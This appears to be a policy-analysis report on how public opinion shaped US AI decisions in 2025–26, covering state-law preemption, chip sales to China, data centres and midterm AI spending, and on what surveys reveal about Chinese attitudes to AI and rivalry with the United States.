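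Across 24 questions, the elites' estimates of public opinion barely correlated with the public's actual answers. The correlation was 0.06, compared with at least 0.58 in similar studies of domestic politics. On one question, 97% of the elites overestimated public opposition to moving supply chains to friendly countries if this raised prices.

In 2018 the researchers added an experiment in which 588 elites and 1,000 members of the public read about an invented invasion in Africa. Half of each group read that NATO supported sending troops to push the invaders out, and the other half read that NATO opposed it. NATO's support raised the public's backing for intervention by 19 points, but elites' estimates of that backing rose by only 4. The public's own estimates were more accurate than the elites'.

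When politicians misjudge public opinion, policy may not follow it even if they want it to. Suppose 60% of a senator's voters would accept higher prices to reduce trade with China, but she thinks only 35% would. She votes for more trade and believes she has represented them. Something similar may have happened in 1993, when the Clinton administration decided to withdraw from Somalia after a deadly battle. Officials expected the public to turn against the mission, although polls showed more willingness to stay than they assumed. But the officials may have been predicting how voters would feel after more deaths, which a poll taken at the time couldn't measure.

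None of the 24 questions was about AI or China, so it isn't clear in which direction officials would misjudge public opinion on either. An official who thinks voters care only about prices might see no harm in selling chips to China. On domestic issues, researchers often blame lobbying for such errors, because legislators who hear constantly from companies can mistake the companies' demands for the public's. The risk is particularly high with AI laws because technology companies lobby heavily on them.

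### Five decisions compared

The table compares what the public wanted with what influential people wanted in five decisions, and gives each outcome as of early December 2026. The polls are national, so they are only a rough guide to opinion in any one state.

| Decision | Public | Influential people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | 66% wanted more regulation of AI | White House and technology trade groups for; many state lawmakers against | No federal law, and the main House bill now leaves stricter state laws in place |
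| Chip sales to China | 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to adversaries (2024) | Trump and Nvidia for; Anthropic and many in Congress against | Trump approved some sales in 2025; Congress was close to tightening controls |
| Slowing AI down | 77% wanted a slowdown or a pause, but voters split if it might mean falling behind | Trump against; some company leaders for | No slowdown, but a voluntary accord on safety |
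| State AI laws of 2026 | 66% wanted more regulation of AI | White House and trade groups against strict laws | Connecticut passed a broad law, Colorado weakened its law and Utah's bill failed |
| Data centres in Texas | 61% opposed building AI data centres | Trump for building them | Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause, then lost his election |

### State laws and the attempts to override them

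In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The head of a trade association had defended the ban as important in the race with China, so the race argument failed that time. But public pressure probably didn't defeat the ban, since few Americans considered AI a priority then. Senators may have worried about how voters would react later, or listened to state officials who didn't want to lose power.

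The White House and Republicans in Congress kept trying to override state AI laws. Lawmakers made a new attempt in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that the administration has no power to override state laws by itself.

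Members of the House looked for a compromise. A draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on the developers of the largest models to explain risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents.

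On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline that would turn this limit into a minimum standard. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

This is the clearest sign of Congress moving towards what the public says it wants. The election probably made it possible, because Democrats had just won the House and Trahan no longer needed Republicans as much. But voters chose Democrats for many reasons. The polls also show support for regulation in general, and someone who wants strict rules for AI may prefer a single national law. At a panel on 1 December, even EPIC's director accepted that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard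 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The states took different approaches. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law after CCIA, a technology trade group, asked him to veto it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court. EPIC said the new version, which relies mainly on notices, dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

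In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that four months later Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a Republican primary against a sitting state senator. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

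People in different regions have fairly similar views of AI, so public opinion can't easily explain why the three states acted so differently. Who opposed each bill probably mattered more. Lamont, a Democrat, could disappoint a trade group, but Utah's Republican senators had more to lose from defying a Republican White House.

### Chip sales to China

Congress nearly restricted chip sales to China in 2025 through the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips bound for China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the measure from the annual defence bill. That December, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

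In 2024, most voters told pollsters they didn't want even AI models to reach adversaries, so elites who supported chip sales to China seem to have prevailed over the majority. But by May 2026, none of the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Beijing itself had restricted some purchases. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

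The debate turned against Nvidia in autumn 2026. The New York Times reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a Singapore data centre company that was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang admitted an affair with her and resigned, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it.

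According to Common Dreams' press release *New Poll* (2026), voters wanted to pause Nvidia's chip sales to China.

By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put three measures on chips into the new defence bill. One would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described a November version that made this ban permanent. A second measure would require a way to track chips sold abroad, and a third would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

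Legislators and rival companies had been pushing for the three measures all along, so public anger alone does not explain Nvidia's defeat. A House committee approved an early version of the first measure by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By July, lawmakers were already moving to add all three to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This was before the scandal and the election, when only about one American in ten considered AI a national priority. The scandal then gave the measures more momentum.

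The measures may also oppose the president less than they seem to. Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have them. His Commerce Department had tightened a related rule in November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's broader system of worldwide licences.

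### The refusal to slow down

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down, but Trump refused, citing competition with China. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) describes his view that guardrails would hamper America in that race. Because he gave the race as his reason, his refusal is the most direct test of public influence on it, and the simplest reading is that he overruled the public.

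But Americans were split in a Politico poll, quoted by Goddard, when the question mentioned the risk of falling behind. Trump gave that same risk as the reason for his decision, so he could claim that about half the country agreed with his reason.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord on internal safety controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, has no legal force and does not require companies to slow down. It may have been a concession to public worry, a concession to company leaders who had called for caution, or a way to avoid stricter laws. The accord followed a summer of security incidents, so its timing fits all three explanations.

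As of early December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to reduce AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. Trahan's revised bill would require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models and to let auditors check. These proposals respond to voters' concerns about safety but don't challenge the goal of staying ahead.

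### Abbott's pause in Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, is a better example of a politician bending to public opinion. He paused data centres in his state before the election, even though Trump was promoting them. In August Trump had written that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor".

A September poll of 1,503 likely voters by The New York Times and Siena shows why a Republican might have disagreed. Overall, 61% opposed building AI data centres and 34% supported it. People who had voted for Trump in 2024 split 49% to 47% in favour, while 60% of independents were opposed. A governor in a close election could order a pause without losing many Republican votes, and could hope to win votes from everyone else.

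Abbott lost anyway, though he might have lost by more without the pause. Voters may also have doubted that he meant it, or cared more about something else. Without his campaign's private polls, it is hard to be sure that he was responding to voters. The pause was also about local construction, not how far ahead of China America should be.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

AI companies and investors tried to influence the election through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen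 Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Well over a quarter of the money went to a single Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

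In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, largely on safe seats, where the favourite would probably have won without help. It had started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites.

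Donors can buy advertisements, but voters may dislike the donors, and in 2026 a candidate could attack an opponent for being backed by AI money. The industry was also outspent. Democratic advertising against data centres cost $140 million, nearly twice the AI super PACs' total spending.

The advertisements that Newsweek describes from close contests were about money for corporations and the cost of living. If the public had demanded a race, the candidates should have promised to beat China. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Andrews said Graham cared more about promoting a data centre than about the cost of living. Husted had responded to voters' concerns with a bill to stop data centres from raising household electricity costs, but it failed to pass and he lost. Some candidates may well have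 talked about China, but it wasn't what made AI an issue in these races.

### Did supporting AI cost incumbents their seats?

Newsweek concluded that the lawmakers who most favoured accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. It had used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1, an "AI Skeptic", to 5, an "AI Booster". By the day after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost, and 13 of them were boosters. Two of the five defeated Republican senators were also boosters. Newsweek gave that share as 60%, but it is 40%.

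These figures alone don't support the conclusion, because they leave out the Republicans who won. In the table's hypothetical example, 15 of 200 House Republicans lose their seats.

| | Boosters | Boosters who lost | Others | Others who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If most Republicans are boosters | 170 | 13 (8%) | 30 | 2 (7%) |
| If half of Republicans are boosters | 100 | 13 (13%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |

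Supporting AI makes almost no difference in the first case, but in the second, boosters are more than six times as likely to lose. Newsweek's article doesn't give the number of boosters among the winners, so either could be true. But congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 out of 5 on support for data centres, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so the typical Republican leaned towards the booster side on that issue.

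The simpler explanation for these losses is that it was a bad year for Republicans. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, took the Senate 56 to 44 and gained six governorships. In such a year, any opinion that Republicans share will seem to have lost them seats, and a newspaper could have found much the same pattern by running this analysis on tax cuts or border security. The scores also depend partly on votes in Congress, where members usually side with their party, so a high score may partly measure loyalty to Trump.

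The results for candidates backed by the super PACs also suggest a general swing against the Republican Party. If voters had been punishing candidates for supporting AI, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Most of those in close races lost whichever network supported them. Democrats also had no clear advantage on the issue. In the September New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on data centres and 40% trusted Democrats more.

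AI could still have made some defeats worse. South Carolina seldom elects Democrats to the Senate, and Andrews made data centres central to her campaign there. A proper test would compare how much ground AI boosters and other Republicans in similar districts lost since 2024. It would also need the full results, because Newsweek's count was early and Republicans went on to lose many more House seats.

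Primaries avoid the problem because everyone in them belongs to the same party. Fiefia's large victory in Utah and the New York contest, in which both leading candidates favoured AI safety, suggest that supporting AI rules at least did not hurt candidates. But two primaries are too few to show much more than that, and voters in both had other reasons for their choices.

### Why opinion reached some decisions and not others

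Voters had the most influence in local ballot measures on data centres, where they could decide directly. They probably influenced Abbott, and the election they decided has helped state AI laws survive. These three cases were not about China. In the two that were, public opinion did not clearly determine what happened. Trump refused to slow down, and the controls on chips came mostly from Congress, helped by a scandal.

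One reason is that foreign policy is harder to see, and voters can't punish a decision they haven't heard of. Anyone in town can watch a data centre go up, but the public learned how many chips the Commerce Department had approved for China only when a House committee chairman released the records in November 2026, six months after the date they covered. Another reason is that a town council answers to a few thousand people who may all be angry about the same building, while a president answers to the whole country, which is divided about AI when a lead over China is at stake.

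Voters may still have slowed the American side of the race without meaning to. People who vote against a data centre out of concern for their water supply aren't rejecting the race with China, but their votes affect AI companies as if they were. A company refused in one town has to find another site, and enough refusals could leave it with less computing power.

The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding chip restrictions to the new defence bill, and polls suggest that most voters favour such restrictions too. Congress would therefore act the same way whether it was following its leaders or the public, so the bill won't show how much influence the public has over chip exports. A better test may come in 2027, when Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's export decisions. If the hearings keep those decisions in the news,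 an administration that still wants to sell chips to China will have to do so while the public is paying attention.

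## What the Chinese public thinks about AI and rivalry with the United States

People in China are among the world's most enthusiastic about AI, and most see the United States as a threat. These two findings don't establish that the Chinese public wants to beat America to advanced AI. A nurse in Chengdu might like the AI on her phone, feel proud that DeepSeek is Chinese and distrust the US government, yet have no view on which country should reach AGI first.

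Pollsters have often measured the Chinese public's optimism about AI products, but they have measured its pride in Chinese technology less directly. Much less evidence exists on whether people support racing the United States, and most of it comes from questions about other topics.

### Optimism about AI products

The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In its 2026 AI Monitor, 85% of Chinese respondents thought so, compared with 38% of Americans, according to The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance*. In an Ipsos poll published in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, the figures were 78% and 35%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which tracks the Ipsos series, says the Chinese figure rose nine points between 2022 and 2025. Chinese optimism about AI therefore predates both DeepSeek's success and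 the race talk that followed ChatGPT.

The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne found similar enthusiasm in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Among Chinese respondents, 92% accepted or approved of AI, 82% had experienced or seen its benefits, and only 10% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. A smaller majority, 68%, were willing to trust it.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who wrote the Korea Times article, has an explanation that doesn't involve rivalry. He argues that AI competes with expensive professionals in rich countries, while elsewhere it supplies expertise that people never had. A farmer who has never met an agronomist has little to lose from an AI that diagnoses crop diseases. This may be true of rural China, but it fits the big cities less well, where people already have doctors and accountants. Frey also mentions a theory that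 people who grew up during fast economic growth are less likely to think that one group's gain is another's loss. He sees some truth in it, but notes that fast-growing Poland and Ireland are less enthusiastic about AI than Spain and Italy.

Chinese experts don't necessarily share the public's optimism. Frey cites a recent survey in which AI researchers educated in Asia thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than those educated in North America or Europe did.

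### Pride in Chinese technology

In spring 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center surveyed Chinese adults by phone. Smeltz and Dong, in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, report that 76% called technology and innovation very important to China's influence in the world, almost as many as said so of military strength (79%). Among Americans asked about their own country's influence, 62% said the same of technology. Chinese respondents were also more likely than Americans to believe that their country's unique character makes it the greatest in the world (69% against 53%).

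These questions were about the nation, not its companies, and "technology" covers high-speed trains and rockets as well as AI. The London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether China or the United States leads in AI, but it did not poll in China (Chen 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). Among Americans, 51% put the United States ahead and 24% China. Pew's June survey found the opposite, so it would be unwise to guess how Chinese people would answer.

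People have shown pride in a particular AI company more openly online. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on the social network Weibo that DeepSeek might be a big enough achievement to change the nation's fortunes. Posts like his show that some people were proud, but they can't show how many, because users with no interest in DeepSeek had little reason to post, platforms promote some posts, and censors remove others.

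### What elite students think about the risks

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. They based several questions on American polls, so the answers to those can be roughly compared with American ones.

Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Only 17% thought it could threaten the human race, while in a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans considered human extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. The students also ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This ranking doesn't set Chinese students apart, because American adults had also put AI last when the research organization Rethink Priorities asked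 them a nearly identical question.

When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, the most common first choice was surveillance or loss of privacy (27%), followed by existential risk. A person can consider extinction the worst risk of AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to end humanity. The risks that Corvino and Li report include wealth inequality but not job loss, which is one of Americans' main worries, so we can't tell from their results whether the students shared it.

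Although the students were optimistic about AI, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. In polls a year earlier, 51% to 61% of Americans had supported a pause. Fear of falling behind doesn't easily explain the students' opposition, because every country would have stopped at the same time. But some may have thought that a pause would preserve America's lead, or that American companies would cheat.

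A separate Chinese poll found a similar pattern. It came from the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, whose head, the scientist Zeng Yi, argued in China Daily for putting safety first. Only 27% of respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 91% wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in social services.

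Most of the students (61%) disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. Some of the 61% may have thought AI would be unsafe even with cooperation. But survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and agreeing here meant saying that cooperation was unnecessary, so this tendency would have made support for cooperation look lower than it was.

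### Attitudes to the United States

In a survey from the winter of 2025–26, 73% of Chinese adults called the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller pilot the summer before (Zeller, Sexton and Liu 2026, *Threat and Opportunity*). Those who saw a threat mostly had Taiwan (83%) and America's economic influence (80%) in mind. Yet 68% of respondents thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation. Zeller and colleagues treat this as a sign that the public sees room for cooperation. That may be right, but respondents could also have counted competing for the same technology as a common interest.

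*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), came closer to the subject of an AI race. Respondents rated how seriously 17 problems threatened China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Strategic competition with the United States ranked first, averaging 3.60. "Technological blockade and decoupling" scored 3.28. Uncontrolled AGI and superintelligence ranked thirteenth at 2.86, above nuclear war.

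These respondents were apparently more worried about other countries holding back Chinese technology than about AI escaping human control. That worry could make them want China to catch up, or just want the restrictions lifted. Only 8% called technological competition the most important factor in relations with the United States, compared with 52% for economic and trade interests. But 79% agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development.

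Such opinions can shift with the news. CISS gave some respondents positive, neutral or negative news reports about US-China trade, then asked for an overall rating of the United States out of 100. The average rating was 41 among people who read no report, 35 after negative reports, 48 after positive ones and 50 after neutral ones. Ratings were oddly at least as high after neutral reports as after positive ones, so the groups may have differed slightly to begin with. The effects still look larger than those of the arms-race messages that Zhang and Dafoe tested on Americans, but a general feeling about a country is probably easier to change than an opinion on military spending.

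In a Chicago Council and Carter Center survey of about 1,000 Chinese respondents, 48% wanted China to share world leadership, 41% wanted it to dominate and 11% wanted it not to lead at all. With a sample of that size, the seven-point gap between the first two could be due to chance. Americans were much less divided when the Council last asked them, in 2023, with 66% preferring shared leadership and 22% wanting dominance.

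Most Chinese respondents (61%) wanted to deal with America through a mixture of friendly cooperation and limits on American power. Those who thought the United States was economically stronger were more likely to favour cooperation alone, while those who thought China was stronger were more likely to favour limiting American power (Broomby 2025, *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance*). Like Pew's results for American men and women, this doesn't fit the simplest version of the rivalry view. But it might just be prudence, since people who think China is weaker have a reason to avoid a fight until it has caught up.

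The table shows how near each survey came to asking about a race.

| Source | Sample | Closest question | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 students, April 2024 | Will AI be safe without US-China cooperation? | 61% disagreed, 26% agreed | What China should do if America won't cooperate |
| Smeltz and Dong | 1,002 adults by phone, April–June 2025 | Should China dominate, share leadership or not lead? | 41% dominate, 48% share, 11% not lead | Whether leadership includes AI |
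| Center for International Security and Strategy | 2,000 adults online, July and September 2025 | How threatening is uncontrolled AGI or superintelligence? | 2.86 out of 5 | Whose AI people fear, and whether China should build it first |
| Zeller and colleagues | 2,506 adults from a survey company's panel, October 2025–January 2026 | Do the countries have common interests in technological innovation? | 68% said yes | Whether people want to cooperate on AI or win |

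A forced-choice question like those in American polls would come closer. Pollsters could ask whether China should develop AI carefully even if the United States stays ahead, or as fast as possible to overtake it. They would still need to reach ordinary people and get honest answers.

### Who answers the surveys

Most of these surveys rely on people who have signed up to answer questions online. Ipsos routinely cautions that its online samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and well-off than the population. Pollsters can set quotas to get the right number of older women or people from the north-east, but villagers who join an online panel may still differ from their neighbours.

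Surveys that miss villagers probably make the public look friendlier to the United States than it is. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* describes research by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, who found that wealthier and better-educated Chinese people tend to be less nationalistic. In the survey by Zeller and colleagues, only 42% of the richest respondents called the United States a threat, and CISS found that people in the largest cities rated foreign countries most highly. The effect on results about AI is less clear. Villagers may have less experience of AI's benefits, but if Frey is right, they also have the most to gain from it.

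The Chicago Council's phone survey could reach people who never join online panels, but interviewers completed only 1,002 interviews from a list of 91,806 working mobile numbers. People willing to discuss foreign policy with a stranger may not be typical of the Chinese public either.

The authorities also influence which questions pollsters ask. Foreign organizations generally have to work through licensed Chinese firms, and their social surveys need official approval. The Communist Party does allow surveys of political attitudes, which China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, calls surprising. Scholars have run them since the 1980s and still do, despite tighter control of research under Xi Jinping. But pollsters can leave out questions they expect to cause trouble. That may be one reason surveys more often ask whether people like AI than whether the government is pursuing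 it too fast.

### Guarded answers

Even people who agree to take part in a survey may not say what they think. The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) reports that the Chicago Council survey team warned that self-censorship and fear of monitoring had probably affected some answers. In the survey, 83% called Russia a friend of China and 76% said the same of North Korea. Yawei Liu of the Carter Center, a co-author of the survey, thought these results went against common sense in China. He may be right, but CISS's online respondents also liked Russia best, and experts can misjudge their own public, as American foreign policy elites did in research by Kertzer and colleagues.

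The students had reason to be careful about their answers, because Corvino and Li paid them through their accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. On the most political questions, about regulation and cooperation with America, most students gave answers that the government would have liked. Those answers may still be sincere, since most Americans also want AI regulation.

One way to look for self-censorship is to count the people who avoid a question. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people say "don't know" or refuse to answer on questions that ask them to judge the regime and on harmless political questions. A similar check on the CISS figures shows nothing unusual, with 2.6% unsure how threatening the situation in the Taiwan Strait was and 2.9% unsure about climate change. But someone who is nervous about a question can give the safe answer instead of refusing.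 *In Search of Self-Censorship* also mentions experiments in which people did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that a survey was affiliated with the Party. This suggests they weren't hiding much, unless they assumed the Party was watching every survey.

### How a list experiment finds hidden opinions

A list experiment lets people express a risky opinion without admitting to it. Researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Each person says how many statements she agrees with, but not which ones. Suppose the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.3. Because the groups were divided at random, the extra 0.7 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 70% of people agree with it. Researchers can't tell whether any individual agrees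 with the sensitive statement, unless she agrees with all of the statements on her list or none.

In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. They also asked the same people directly.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree according to the list experiment |
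|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

Carter and colleagues consider even the lower figures an upper limit on support, because some people may have feared online surveillance too much to give an honest count. But list experiments can also understate support. Someone in a hurry may answer "two" however long the list is, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The researchers checked for such inattention and found it had little effect on their results.

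Carter and colleagues found an average of 28.5 points of concealment, twice the average in a review of 21 studies of authoritarian countries. Other researchers have found less. In *Making the List*, Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang found that people overstated their trust in central and local government by 5 to 14 points. Wenfang Tang found no concealment, though Carter and colleagues argue that the harmless statements he used were too easy for others to check.

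It would be wrong to subtract 28 points from the 85% of Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, because giving an opinion of a chatbot is far less risky than giving one of Xi. Questions about an AI race would fall in between, and it isn't obvious which opinion people would hide. People who think China should slow down may keep quiet if they believe Beijing wants speed, and people who want China to dominate may hold back because officials talk about cooperation. A list experiment could test this by adding a fourth statement such as "China should build the most powerful AI before the United States does, even if that is dangerous".

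### Laughing at America's AI boom

People also use satire to say risky things indirectly. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, a fake Associated Press report spread on WeChat, in which the Democrats told officials to "thoroughly study and grasp the important spirit" of their platform on technology monopolies. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* explains that the phrase imitates the Chinese Communist Party's official style. In the fake report, the Democrats also announced that data centres were for computing, not for speculation, which echoes Xi Jinping's statement that houses are for living in, not for speculation.

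Other jokes compared Trump's AI push with the disasters of the Mao era. A mock propaganda poster blamed the "Great AI Bubble" on a new Gang of Four: Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. A slogan from the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that contributed to a devastating famine, claimed that bolder people would produce bigger harvests. The commentator Cui Mao changed the harvests to computing power.

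The Straits Times interprets these jokes as partly about China, which has also built too many data centres and used less than 40% of its computing capacity in 2025. Mocking America lets people make fun of familiar political excesses without directly challenging their own government.

The jokes treat the American build-up as foolish, not as a lead to fear. People desperate to win a race wouldn't talk that way. But the people who made them may also have been enjoying a rival's bad week. Cui Mao posted on X, which China blocks, so many of his readers were probably abroad. A joke that spreads on WeChat shows only that some people found it funny and that censors didn't remove it immediately.

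## Whether Chinese opinion follows the state or constrains it

Chinese leaders control much more of what their public hears than American leaders do, but they still seem to fear its anger. Studies of territorial disputes suggest Chinese leaders can retreat from a confrontation without losing much support, unless they appear to give in to American threats. Almost none of this research is about AI, so applying it to an AI race involves some guesswork.

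### Two views of Chinese opinion

On one view, the Communist Party produces the opinion it wants. Children learn about the "century of humiliation", from the 1840s to the 1940s, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China. State media apply the lesson to current rivals, and censors remove competing accounts. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* analyses more than 800,000 Weibo posts by state-affiliated media and finds that they regularly disparaged foreign rivals.

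Some poll answers resemble the official line. Broomby reports that in the survey by the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, 91% of Chinese respondents called the people of Taiwan friendly, but only 44% said the same of its government. Beijing makes the same distinction. If the state creates opinion in this way, opinion can't explain Chinese policy on AI, because it would itself be a result of what leaders had decided.

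The other view is that the Party can't fully control public attitudes and has to live with them. People it has taught to be patriotic may accuse it of weakness, and workers who lose their jobs may blame it whatever they learned at school. The studies reviewed in The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* trace popular nationalism partly to commercial newspapers that catered to the public's growing interest in foreign affairs in the 1990s.

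Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu found that Chinese people's political views stayed fairly stable over time, which suggests they don't just repeat the state's latest message. CSIS describes a "silent majority" in Pan and Xu's data that favours economic reform and political liberalism, so public pressure on the Party need not be nationalist.

Chinese officials have a reason to encourage the view that public opinion constrains them. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often says that popular nationalism limits its options for compromise. Claiming that the public would never accept a concession may get a negotiator a better deal, even if the public wouldn't much mind. The National Interest's *China Not Full of Raging Nationalists* reports that officials used to tell foreigners that hardliners in the Party would gain ground unless other countries softened their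 policies.

Chinese opinion may partly follow the state and partly constrain it. *Harnessing the Masses*, a Yale dissertation (Yue 2021), finds that the state can mobilize nationalism behind hawkish policies in favourable circumstances, such as territorial disputes, but that blind patriotism and passive loyalty don't fully explain how the public responds.

### Is Chinese nationalism rising?

If nationalism were pushing leaders towards rivalry, it should have grown as China's foreign policy became tougher. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested this with the Beijing Area Study, a survey of the capital's residents that Peking University repeated 11 times between 1998 and 2015. According to ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings*, from 2002 it asked how far people agreed with three statements:

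- They would rather be citizens of China than of any other country.
- China is a better country than most others.
- Everyone should support their government even when it is wrong.

By 2015 the share who strongly agreed had fallen sharply for the first and third statements and risen slightly for the second. The share who agreed "somewhat" with the first and third had grown, which probably means that many people had become milder nationalists rather than stopped being nationalists.

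People born after 1978 were less likely than older people to agree strongly with any of the nationalist statements. The exception to the downward trend was 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics, when more than 70% of young respondents said they would prefer Chinese citizenship to any other, up from about half in 2007. By 2015 barely a quarter strongly agreed with the nationalist statements. If the Games caused the rise, as ChinaFile assumes, a huge state-run celebration can increase nationalism, but only temporarily.

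Johnston concludes that other causes may better explain China's coercive behaviour at sea, such as elite opinion, the preferences of top leaders or the security dilemma. His data cover only one city, although a national survey in 2008 got almost identical results. They end in 2015, before the trade war, the chip controls and DeepSeek, so they can't rule out a later rise in nationalism.

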